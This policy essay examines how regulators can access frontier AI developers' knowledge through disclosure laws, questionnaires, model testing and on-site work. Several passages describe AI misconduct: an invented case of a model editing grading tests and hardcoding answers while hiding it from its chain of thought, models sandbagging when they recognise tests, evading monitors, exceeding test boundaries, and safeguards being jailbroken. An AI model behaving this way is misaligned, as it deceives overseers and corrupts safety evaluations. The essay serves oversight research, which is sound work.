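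When METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, the average answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's staff reported the smallest change of any group. METR thinks this may be because they had the earlier gap between felt and measured speed in mind. If so, people can adjust their impressions after reading about other people's errors, though METR's staff may not have adjusted by the right amount. METR has worked inside Anthropic since August 2026, so its staff now also have more insider impressions of their own to adjust.

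The trial is limited evidence about safety judgements. METR cited it when casting doubt on the survey of 16 staff, but the trial measured how well people judge their own speed, while Anthropic's main question was what a model could do. The trial is even weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o's testers could sense a change in the model's manner. It is most relevant to the fourfold gain reported for Mythos Preview, because that figure depends on a comparison with working without AI, which staff had probably not done for some time.

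### What to ask before deferring to an insider

When a developer's staff assure an official that a new model is not dangerous, the official should ask for a forecast that could turn out to be wrong, with a date and a probability. METR suggested that Anthropic's survey offer an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people write in any percentage. Staff can give a number even when they can't explain it, so this works for knowledge that really is hard to put into words. If the company keeps the forecasts and someone checks them later, officials will gradually learn whose impressions to trust, and staff will get some of the feedback they now lack.

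The official should also find out how each person formed their impression: which version they used, for how long, with what tools and on what work, and how they would have noticed if they were wrong. An engineer who has worked every day for six weeks with code the model wrote probably knows what it gets wrong, but has no special ability to tell whether the model would deceive a user once in a million conversations, and may not realise that the two judgements differ.

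The official should ask to see the answers staff gave before anyone at the company discussed them. If the company then questioned staff who gave alarming answers, it should also have questioned some who gave reassuring ones. Redwood would prefer an outside party to run such surveys, which seems right, since employees know which answer would let their company release the model.

Acting on a worry about a model requires less evidence than accepting a reassurance. A tester who feels that a model is off need not be right very often to be useful, because acting on the worry may take only a few days of extra testing. Even if OpenAI's testers had raised four false alarms for every real one, holding back the GPT-4o update to look for the cause would still have been worthwhile. People usually stop looking for problems once they feel reassured, so a mistaken reassurance is likely to go unnoticed until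 after release. An official can therefore reasonably order a test because of a vague worry, but should want evidence from outside the company before accepting a vague reassurance, as METR did with Opus 4.6.

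## What mandatory disclosure can carry

The law determines whether an official can insist on documents such as a dated forecast from a developer's staff or a note of which model version each person used. Frontier developers now face disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. These laws differ in whether they call for conclusions, reasons, raw data or answers to further questions.

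### What the four laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its stricter rules cover companies that have used at least $10^{26}$ computing operations to train one model and earn more than $500 million a year. Kodama and Chen explain that these companies must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, and that California can fine them up to $1 million each time they fail to follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a model deceives the company to get around its controls, the company generally has 15 days to report it, unless the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it. The framework may explain the company's reasoning in general terms, but the state receives mostly conclusions about a particular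 model.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing risk if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, so disclosure does not depend entirely on the company's own wording. This protection could help bring out a secret, but an engineer who only feels that a model is slightly off would probably not meet the standard.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened registration in November. The attorney general is setting up a team to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The law is similar to California's but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The report can be very brief. IRMI, a publisher of insurance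 guidance, lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the public won't see them (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Unlike a reader of a published framework, an auditor can ask for the records behind a claim.

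The EU's AI Act goes further, mainly through a code of practice that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed. Meta declined to sign and must show that it complies in some other way. Signatories have worked under the code since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen say enforcement starts in August 2026. For each model, signatories must send the European AI Office a report in which they justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state when that justification would no longer hold. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. When they report a serious incident, they must trace the root cause and the chain of events. The Act also lets the Commission demand further information.

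| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who reads the documents | What they contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Mostly conclusions |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | The public and a new state office | Mostly conclusions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 2027, audits from 2028 | Auditors, among others | Depends on what auditors ask for |
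| EU AI Act and code | In force | The European AI Office and outside evaluators | Reasons, a little raw data, answers on request |

### One anomaly written up four ways

Premise 4, that required documents cannot carry what staff know, is easier to test on a single event. Suppose a developer is using reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks, and over one weekend the model's pass rate rises from 61% to 78%. On Monday, staff discover that the model has been editing the tests that grade its work. They fix the problem and continue training. This case is invented, but METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes monitoring that caught GPT-5 cheating many times.

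In the shortest account, the company would report in one sentence of the system card that the model had exploited a weakness in a grader, and that the company had found and corrected the problem. The official would then know what to ask about, but couldn't tell whether the correction worked.

A reasoned account might take two pages. Staff read 200 of the weekend's successful attempts and found 44 in which the model had altered the tests, enough to explain the whole rise. They went back to Friday's checkpoint and stopped the model from changing the test files. They also penalized the model whenever a monitoring program detected talk of altering tests in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Then they read another 200 successes and found no cheating. With this much detail, the official can argue with the company. Finding no cases in 200 is compatible with a true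 rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. And the penalty may have taught the model to keep cheating without mentioning the tests. An official could learn to raise either objection without having trained a model.

With the raw logs and transcripts, the official's analysts can search all 8,000 successes since the fix instead of relying on the company's sample. They find 12 in which the model left the tests alone but wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. At that rate, 0.15%, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about three times in four. The company had reported honestly, but its account was wrong. But the analysts found these cases only because they thought to look for this kind of cheating, and they can't tell from the logs whether staff had already noticed it and decided it didn't matter.

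So the official asks the staff whether anyone had seen the model recognise test inputs. One engineer had, and took it for a harmless quirk. The official then asks whether the penalty applied to any other tasks. Nobody is sure, and when they check, they find that three more groups of tasks used the same settings. Finally, the official asks whether anyone wanted to stop the run. A second engineer did, because the model's reasoning since the fix reads "too clean". When pressed for an example, the engineer says that the model hardly mentions tests any more, even where an honest programmer would. The analysts can count these mentions, and find that they have fallen from 31% of transcripts to 4%.

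The second engineer may still feel that something else is wrong without being able to say what. In this example, only that feeling supports premise 4, and it might be mistaken. Longer documents and direct questions could supply everything else that the summary left out. Because the engineer is invented and can explain as much as the example needs, the case shows how to look for knowledge that is hard to put into writing, but not how much of it exists.

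Under the present laws, California and New York might never learn of the episode, because nobody was harmed. The AI Office might receive the reasoned account and could ask for more. Five successes picked at random from the weekend would have had a 71% chance of including an altered test, but five from after the fix would almost certainly have missed the subtler cheating.

### Questions that changed the answer

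Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR sent it an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on when interpreting its tests. METR reported that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later said that the public report left out the checklist's specific wording and some details, but that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Readers of the report therefore can't judge for themselves whether OpenAI's answers justified METR's added confidence.

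METR published the questions, but not the answers, from a similar exercise with Anthropic. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic's staff had seen.

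In the broadest item, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. This is a sensible response to what Collins called mismatched saliences, because it makes the developer responsible for disclosing what the questioner didn't think to ask about. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong or incomplete could object.

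METR asked Anthropic how much pressure training had put on the model's chain of thought. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, their absence from its chain of thought is weaker evidence that it has none. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR requested details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. It later published information about the issue in a system card for another model.

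METR learned this through documents, a shared Slack channel and calls, without working inside the company. The company had not known the right answer until someone asked twice. This counts against premise 4, but it depended on who read the documents. METR had studied chains of thought and knew why "negligible" needed checking. An official working through the same checklist might have accepted the answer without checking it.

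METR also could not verify everything in the written answers. Anthropic estimated the increase in effective compute from an earlier model to Opus 4, but METR could not check the figures directly. To catch misleading answers, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen what the company wrote. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR had interviewed one employee by publication. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, which is reassuring but not very strong evidence.

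The questioning also improved the risk report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with the report. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

Questionnaires have since become a regular part of METR's work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that combined nonpublic information with access to their most capable internal models. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received updated questionnaire answers and a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, the software that lets the model work on code. The guide put some of OpenAI's elicitation craft in writing. Since METR could also run the model, it is hard to tell how useful the answers would have been alone.

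### Numbers without an explanation

OpenAI's release of its pretraining loss in November 2026 is the best example of raw data that outsiders could use without asking the company questions. The company measured how well its base models predicted a fixed set of its own code, and Cotra and Denain used the figures to show that the loss had begun falling much faster in early 2026. Others drew different lessons from the same chart. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took it as evidence that developers were still gaining from pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed to the long flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years had come almost entirely from later training.

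These readings are compatible, but none of them explains why the curve bent. The most alarming explanation is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a less alarming one. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. gw does not insist that this is right, but argues that METR should have considered it. OpenAI's staff presumably know a good deal about which explanation is better, and could probably settle much of the dispute by listing the computing power used for each model and the main changes between models. The missing knowledge therefore seems to be secret rather than tacit.

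Raw numbers can also mislead when a detail of the method is missing. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A new tokenizer that produces 10% fewer tokens raises the loss by about 11% even if the model predicts the text as well as before. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer one uses fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, the change accounts for part of the flat stretch. OpenAI could resolve the doubt with one sentence about its method.

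Pachocki hoped that loss would become a measure for comparing developers. Twelve days after the release, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. No law had compelled either company to publish. A regulator could now reasonably ask other developers for the same chart, since two competitors have published it and survived.

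### A small model in place of a document

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would require any company that releases a frontier model to also release a much smaller "analog model", rather than more text. Anyone could download the analog model, test it and take it apart. The company would train it on the same data with the same objectives as the large model, then train it to imitate the large model (distillation). It would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and come out one to three months later.

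Unlike a written report, an analogue could carry knowledge that nobody has put into words. If training on a certain mixture of data gives models an odd habit, the small analogue might develop it too, and outsiders could find it even if nobody at the company had noticed it.

Whether a small analogue would work depends on how closely it resembles the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. Researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in several models, and a vector learned on a 0.5-billion-parameter model cut the trigger's success from nearly 100% to under 5% in a 3-billion-parameter model. Another set of vectors carried over from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion. These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the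 size of the smaller ones, while an analogue would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the model it represents.

Size matters because some training methods behave differently in large runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little or even cause harm in small runs, and become valuable only with much more compute. A dangerous ability could similarly appear only in the large model. Distillation also copies the finished model's answers, so the analogue might reveal little about the checkpoints and failed fixes that came before.

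Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an analogue with 8 billion parameters at $92,759. This looks too low if the company uses the same data. They allow 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training, enough for perhaps 200 billion tokens, while the largest Arcee model was trained on 17 trillion. The true cost could be several million dollars, which a frontier developer could still afford. The delay is a more serious drawback for regulators. An analogue that arrives a month after release can help researchers, but not an official who has to decide whether the release should go ahead.

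### Why required documents disappoint

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that laws requiring disclosure rarely achieve what lawmakers hope. It mainly concerns documents for ordinary people, such as loan terms, medical consent forms and privacy notices. For disclosure to help, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must supply it properly, and people must read it, understand it and make better decisions as a result. Each step often fails. Long documents overwhelm readers, and each new one competes with the others for their attention.

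The last step should be easier for a regulator than for someone signing a mortgage, since officials read disclosures as part of their job and can hire experts and ask questions. The first two steps are no easier, because lawmakers have to decide what developers should reveal about a technology that changes within months, and developers can comply in many ways without being informative.

One problem with mandatory disclosure is boilerplate. The GPT-5 system card says that OpenAI's reasoning models "learn to refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeats this sentence in a nearly identical passage on data filtering and reinforcement learning. The passage may well be true of both models, but readers can't learn from it what changed between them. A law could address this by requiring companies to list how each model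 differs from the previous one, since they couldn't copy that list from the last card.

Selective emphasis is harder to prevent because every statement can be accurate. METR complained that Anthropic's pilot report didn't make clear which evidence its conclusions depended on. METR suggested identifying the findings that would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently, which makes it harder for a developer to hide a weak but crucial result among strong ones. Anthropic did mark each redaction, and METR confirmed that the markings were accurate, so readers at least knew where something was missing.

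The official who receives a report may also be unable to interpret it. California's incident reports go to an agency whose usual work includes wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's office is part of its Department of Financial Services, though either may hire capable people. States could share the staff who interpret reports, as well as the reports themselves. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential reports. Sharing reports this way would help if one state's staff can recognise what another's would miss.

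Finally, developers may learn to satisfy whatever measure the law uses. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and that each developer cross a limit only after getting better at understanding and monitoring its models. But loss measures only pretraining. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had similar pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A company near the limit could keep improving its models by focusing on reinforcement learning.

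In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models (ones anyone can download) with the same base-model perplexity, capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If frontier developers are similar, a limit on loss would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure they are, because a company facing a limit would try harder to get around it. Loss is still useful to an official who sees it alongside other measures, but less useful as the only number a company has to keep above a limit.

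Defenders of disclosure reply that critics often judge it by the wrong standard. Richard Craswell's *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success or Failure* (2013) distinguishes between helping buyers choose among existing products and pushing sellers to improve them. Disclosure can push sellers to improve even if most buyers never read it. Anthropic's revisions to its risk report are a small example, since METR's questions led the company to look again at its own training. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, argues that disclosure works when the information fits into decisions people already make. This suggests tying each document to a decision. A quarterly summary that arrives when no decision is pending will probably get less attention than an answer an official needs before a release.

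### What AI agents write down

AI agents may make more of this knowledge available to regulators, though this inference needs testing. When a researcher abandons an experiment after looking at a graph, they may never write down why. An agent doing the same job usually leaves a record of its commands, the results and some written reasoning. In TasteVal, for example, the models' research choices were recorded in writing from the start. No official could read all such records from a frontier developer, but another AI model could search them, as one did with the coding sessions of METR's staff.

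An agent's written reasoning may not be the real reason for what it did. METR's 2025 results on complicated tasks were fairly encouraging. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. Simple habits are more worrying, because a model can act on them without writing anything down. METR's *Notes* also describe an experiment in which a little extra training made four models better at following instructions about what to write in their chains of thought. Their average success rate rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low, but models that can control their written reasoning could leave a misleading record.

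Agents' logs would also omit much of what people contribute. If a manager rejects an agent's plan in a meeting, or two engineers agree over lunch that a result looks wrong, the log will show only that the agent received new instructions. A developer could ask staff to add a sentence of explanation whenever they overrule an agent, which would take little time and would record some of the judgements that are now hardest to recover.

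The EU code requires signatories to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but an investigator may also need records from an ordinary week months before the incident, when the model first developed a behavior that nobody noticed. Keeping the agents' logs from every frontier training run would probably cost little compared with the run itself, and officials would need to read them only when they had a question.

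## What regulators can learn by testing models themselves

A regulator that can run a model can see how it behaves without relying on anyone's description. Premise 5 of the argument for going inside covers both this kind of access and work alongside staff, but the two teach different things. Testing gives an official first-hand experience of the model, which may overlap with what the developer's staff know but doesn't come from them. How much the official learns depends largely on which version the developer provides and what the developer allows the official to do with it.

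### From asking questions to looking inside

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it. White-box access gives testers full access to those internal workings.

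Suppose an official wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network. The official can query the released model to find out what an ordinary customer could get it to do. But if the model refuses, or a filter blocks the request, the official can't tell whether the model would otherwise have succeeded. Usage limits may also prevent enough runs for a reliable estimate, and by then the model is already public.

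To let an official test what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, the developer can switch off the filters and supply a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse. People do get around safeguards. According to Digital Today, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took about six hours to find a way past those on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the model then gave dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared.

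This version may also fail at the break-in, and its chain of thought can help show why. Perhaps the model planned the attack correctly but gave up because a tool returned an error, in which case the official should fix the tool and try again. Or it may have done badly on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model that recognises a test and underperforms could reach the public without the safeguards it needs. Since models have some control over what they write in their chains of thought, finding nothing suspicious there is only moderately reassuring.

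Fine-tuning can help testers find out whether a model has an ability that it isn't showing. They train it a little further on examples of the task done well. If a few dozen examples take it from failing to succeeding, it probably had most of the ability already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it the task. The result also matters if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, because they could get the same ability from it.

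Testers with grey-box access may also see the probability the model gives to each token. The probability of an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, but has to know which answer to look for. Charnock and colleagues note that these probabilities could also help someone work out details of the model's design, such as its size, which is one reason developers hesitate to share them.

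Testers who inspect a model's internals may discover that it recognises a test even when it writes nothing about it. They record the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, during obvious tests and ordinary work, and train a small program called a probe to tell the two apart. They can then weaken that signal inside the model and check whether the model behaves more dangerously. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that can recognise tests might look harmless in all of them. Probes can also be wrong, since one might respond to the tidy wording of the tests rather than to the model's recognition of them.

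To find out when a dangerous habit began, testers need to run the same test on checkpoints from different points in training. If the model started hiding evidence of its actions between two checkpoints saved a week apart, the official can ask what the developer changed that week. Charnock and colleagues class checkpoints as black-box access because testers only have to query each one. A developer nervous about exposing its model's internals could still allow the comparison.

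### Missed dangers and false alarms

Charnock and colleagues argue that shallow access leads testers to both underestimate and overestimate a model's dangers. Testers miss dangers because safeguards hide what the model can do, they can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, or they run out of time. With three weeks or less, they can usually find obvious weaknesses using existing tests, but rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

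False alarms are more likely when testers can't repeat a surprising result or find its cause. Suppose they give a model 40 dangerous tasks, one attempt each, and a faulty grader has a 2% chance of passing any failed attempt. A model that can do none of the tasks would still have a 55% chance of appearing to do at least one. A second run would usually expose the mistake. If the model passed because the answer was in its training data, repeating the test wouldn't help, but searching that data would.

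More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour is very hard to find by querying a model, even for someone who has the whole training set, and detailed documentation of how the developer trained the model is of little use to testers who have only a week. Charnock and colleagues based these arguments on a review of other research and discussions with experts. They did not measure how often either kind of error occurs, so their paper supports deeper access in general better than any particular amount of it.

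### Testing as a skill

Elicitation includes writing the prompts, choosing the tools, deciding how many attempts to allow and sometimes fine-tuning the model. These choices can greatly change a result. In the code-speeding test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its result when Anthropic switched to an experimental scaffold. An official who used only the usual scaffold would have recorded an accurate result but underestimated what the model could do.

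The budget matters too. In a briefing that July, AISI warned that cheaper tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. One reason is simple arithmetic. If a model has a probability $p$ of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is

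$$1 - (1-p)^{k}$$

A model that succeeds at a harmful task 2% of the time looks nearly harmless after one attempt, but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Attackers who can tell when they have succeeded would care about the 87% figure.

Developers don't always test successive models under the same conditions. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that for AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI reported the majority answer from 64 attempts for its o1 model but from only 8 for o3. Readers could easily mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. A regulator that runs its own tests can keep the conditions the same, at least until new models require new methods.

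Testers also have to work out why a model failed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the cause may be an ambiguous task or broken test software. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, has put some of the skill of noticing this into writing, in guidance that takes outside evaluators through designing a test, running elicitation experiments and debugging the results. Ryle's chess player is a reason to doubt that reading the guidance would be enough. A new tester can learn from a manual to check for broken tools, but deciding when to stop looking for a better prompt and accept that the model can't do something probably takes practice.

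Models can still surprise experienced testers. In August 2026, UK AISI described an exercise comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for agents to attack. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, isolating them from its other systems. It had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters, which it told CyberScoop was standard in its cyber testing. The models went further than AISI had anticipated and showed what it called "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors". AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled this. OpenAI (2026) said two outside testers had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test.

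AISI could hardly have learned as much about these models from a system card. But the exercise also shows that a government with unrestricted models needs people who know how to contain them, which is a different skill from getting them to score well.

### What the British and American testers can do

UK AISI is the better equipped of the two main government testing bodies. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, access to leading models before release, and priority use of public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its review of that year.

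Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration recently renamed it. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or no safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few outside evaluators could offer.

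The centre does this with far less money than AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding this year at about $15 million, because it includes part of a government loan, and reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. The centre had no permanent head as of November.

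Neither body has a guaranteed amount of time with each model. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues point out that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The American executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer releases a model to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that it must not be read as a licensing requirement. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Thirty days would be much better than a week, if developers offer it and the centre has enough staff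 to use it.

Both bodies advise and test, but neither can stop a release. Transformer reports that the American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the government put export controls on them, and that its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. AISI has had a more visible effect, at least on developers. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre. This difference may partly reflect what each body was allowed to make public.

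### Experience of the model, not of its making

Government testers can gain experience that a developer's own staff lack. An engineer at Anthropic may know Claude extremely well but have little idea how it compares with an unreleased model from Google, whereas AISI can give both models the same task. Its testers also get some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs, since they sometimes find, with a better prompt or a larger budget, that their last estimate was too low. Charnock and colleagues list the spread of such experience as a security risk, because evaluators who work with several companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another.

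Testers mostly can't learn from a finished model why the developer trained it as it did. OpenAI, for example, could trace ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward only by going back to its training files. Checkpoints narrow the search for a cause but don't complete it. If the developer changed a grader, a dataset and a safety penalty in the week when a habit appeared, the difference between the checkpoints from before and after that week will reflect all three changes.

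Abandoned attempts to fix a model are even harder to recover. Testers can measure how often the released model deceives people, but they can't learn about earlier fixes that failed unless the developer kept those versions of the model and shares them, or someone who was there mentions the fixes.

Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm. Testers could spend 20 days with the model and learn nothing about either. An official could request the company's monitoring policy in writing, but would need logs, or access to staff and their meetings, to find out whether anyone follows it.

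### Whether access produces evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the main objection in its title and asks how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. AISI's work on GPT-5.5 illustrates the problem. OpenAI patched the weakness AISI found, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from completing its final check, according to Digital Today. AISI had access to the model and good evidence that the original safeguards could fail, but no good evidence that the patch worked.

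Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. More access to the same tests would not resolve this. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety, although she considers their role valuable.

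One argument for giving regulators access to models is that nobody outside the company can otherwise check its evidence. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. This is a fair argument against relying on documents alone. If a developer reports that its model can't break into a network, an official who can run the model may find a prompt that disproves the claim, while an official who can only read the report has to trust that the developer's testers tried hard enough.

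But a failed attempt by the official is much weaker evidence than a successful one, so the official has to show how good the attempt was. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the claim a test was designed to examine and the evidence that the result is valid. For the break-in, the official might record that the model had no safeguards, that the testers allowed 100 attempts and tried three scaffolds, and that someone checked the failed transcripts for broken tools or signs of deliberate underperformance. Another laboratory could then repeat the test or identify a better scaffold.

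Transformer reports that the administration stopped the American centre from releasing its model assessments in June, and a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish research where possible. NIST's current list of the centre's work still includes assessments of Chinese models, so the restriction seems to apply mainly to American models. Officials with clearance may have learned a great deal from the unpublished tests, but outside researchers can't check whether the testers tried hard enough to find what the models could do.

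## How working inside a developer passes on knowledge

Government testers can run an unreleased model for weeks without learning why its developer trained it as it did, or whether staff follow the company's own rules. Someone who works in the developer's offices can ask staff about both, but testers could also send those questions in writing. The case for working inside therefore depends on what people learn there that they wouldn't have known to ask about.

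### What a visitor picks up

Evaluators who work inside a developer learn some things by seeing or overhearing what no one thought to tell them. Visitors to a working TEA laser saw the metal frame that held the capacitor, although no one had thought to mention it. Similarly, an evaluator at lunch with a developer's staff might hear one engineer tell another that the team has rerun a test four times because the first result looked odd. The evaluator would have had no reason to ask about reruns, and the engineer wouldn't have mentioned them in a written answer. Overhearing avoids the problem Collins called mismatched saliences, because neither person has to know in advance what the other is missing.

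An evaluator working inside a developer can also ask about decisions before anyone knows how they turned out. If a team changes a grader on Tuesday, the evaluator can ask that day what else the team considered and who disagreed. When someone drafts the system card three months later, the team knows how the change turned out, and people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. The researchers who studied nurses' intuition about infections got useful answers by asking about particular cases, and an evaluator on site can do the same with a case that is still undecided.

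The evaluator can also see what staff worry about from how they spend their time. For example, a team might hold two long meetings about a slight rise in one measure of deception, and none about a much larger drop in a coding score. Probably no document ranks the company's worries, and one written for an outsider would be less reliable than watching the staff work, because they might list what they thought the outsider wanted to hear.

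An evaluator who works inside a developer also learns how its staff use ordinary words. When Anthropic first indicated to METR that training had put "negligible" pressure on a model's chain of thought, it could have meant that someone had measured the pressure and found almost none, or that nobody expected the pressure to matter. An evaluator who has heard colleagues call twenty things negligible, and has seen how several of them turned out, will have a better idea of which they mean.

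An evaluator could learn much of this without working on site. Staff discuss much of their work in chat channels, and a remote evaluator with access to the right ones could read passing remarks, ask about decisions the day they are made and pick up the jargon. METR caught the problem with "negligible" from outside, by asking for details. Working on site adds meetings, lunches and whatever people prefer not to type, and nobody has measured how much of that concerns risk. An outsider's presence can also make staff more guarded. Leicht predicts that if government experts joined a safety team's channel, it would go quiet. The same could happen to an outside evaluator after one unflattering report.

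### Fluency without the ability to do the work

Collins and another sociologist, Robert Evans, call what a long-term visitor can gain *interactional expertise*. It is fluency in a field's talk and judgement, gained through long contact with practitioners, without the ability to do the work. They contrast it with *contributory expertise*, which is the ability to do the work, and with the knowledge people get from reading a field's papers.

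A case from gravitational-wave physics shows why reading may not be enough. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had pioneered the field, co-wrote a paper claiming that signals in his detectors coincided with bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like an important result in a proper journal. Collins asked around and found that hardly anyone in the field had read it, because physicists had stopped believing Weber's claims years before. An official who reads a developer's documents could similarly rely on a test that the staff privately ignore. An insider could prevent this mistake with one sentence, so the knowledge can be put into words but hasn't been written down. The official would still have to know which test to ask about.

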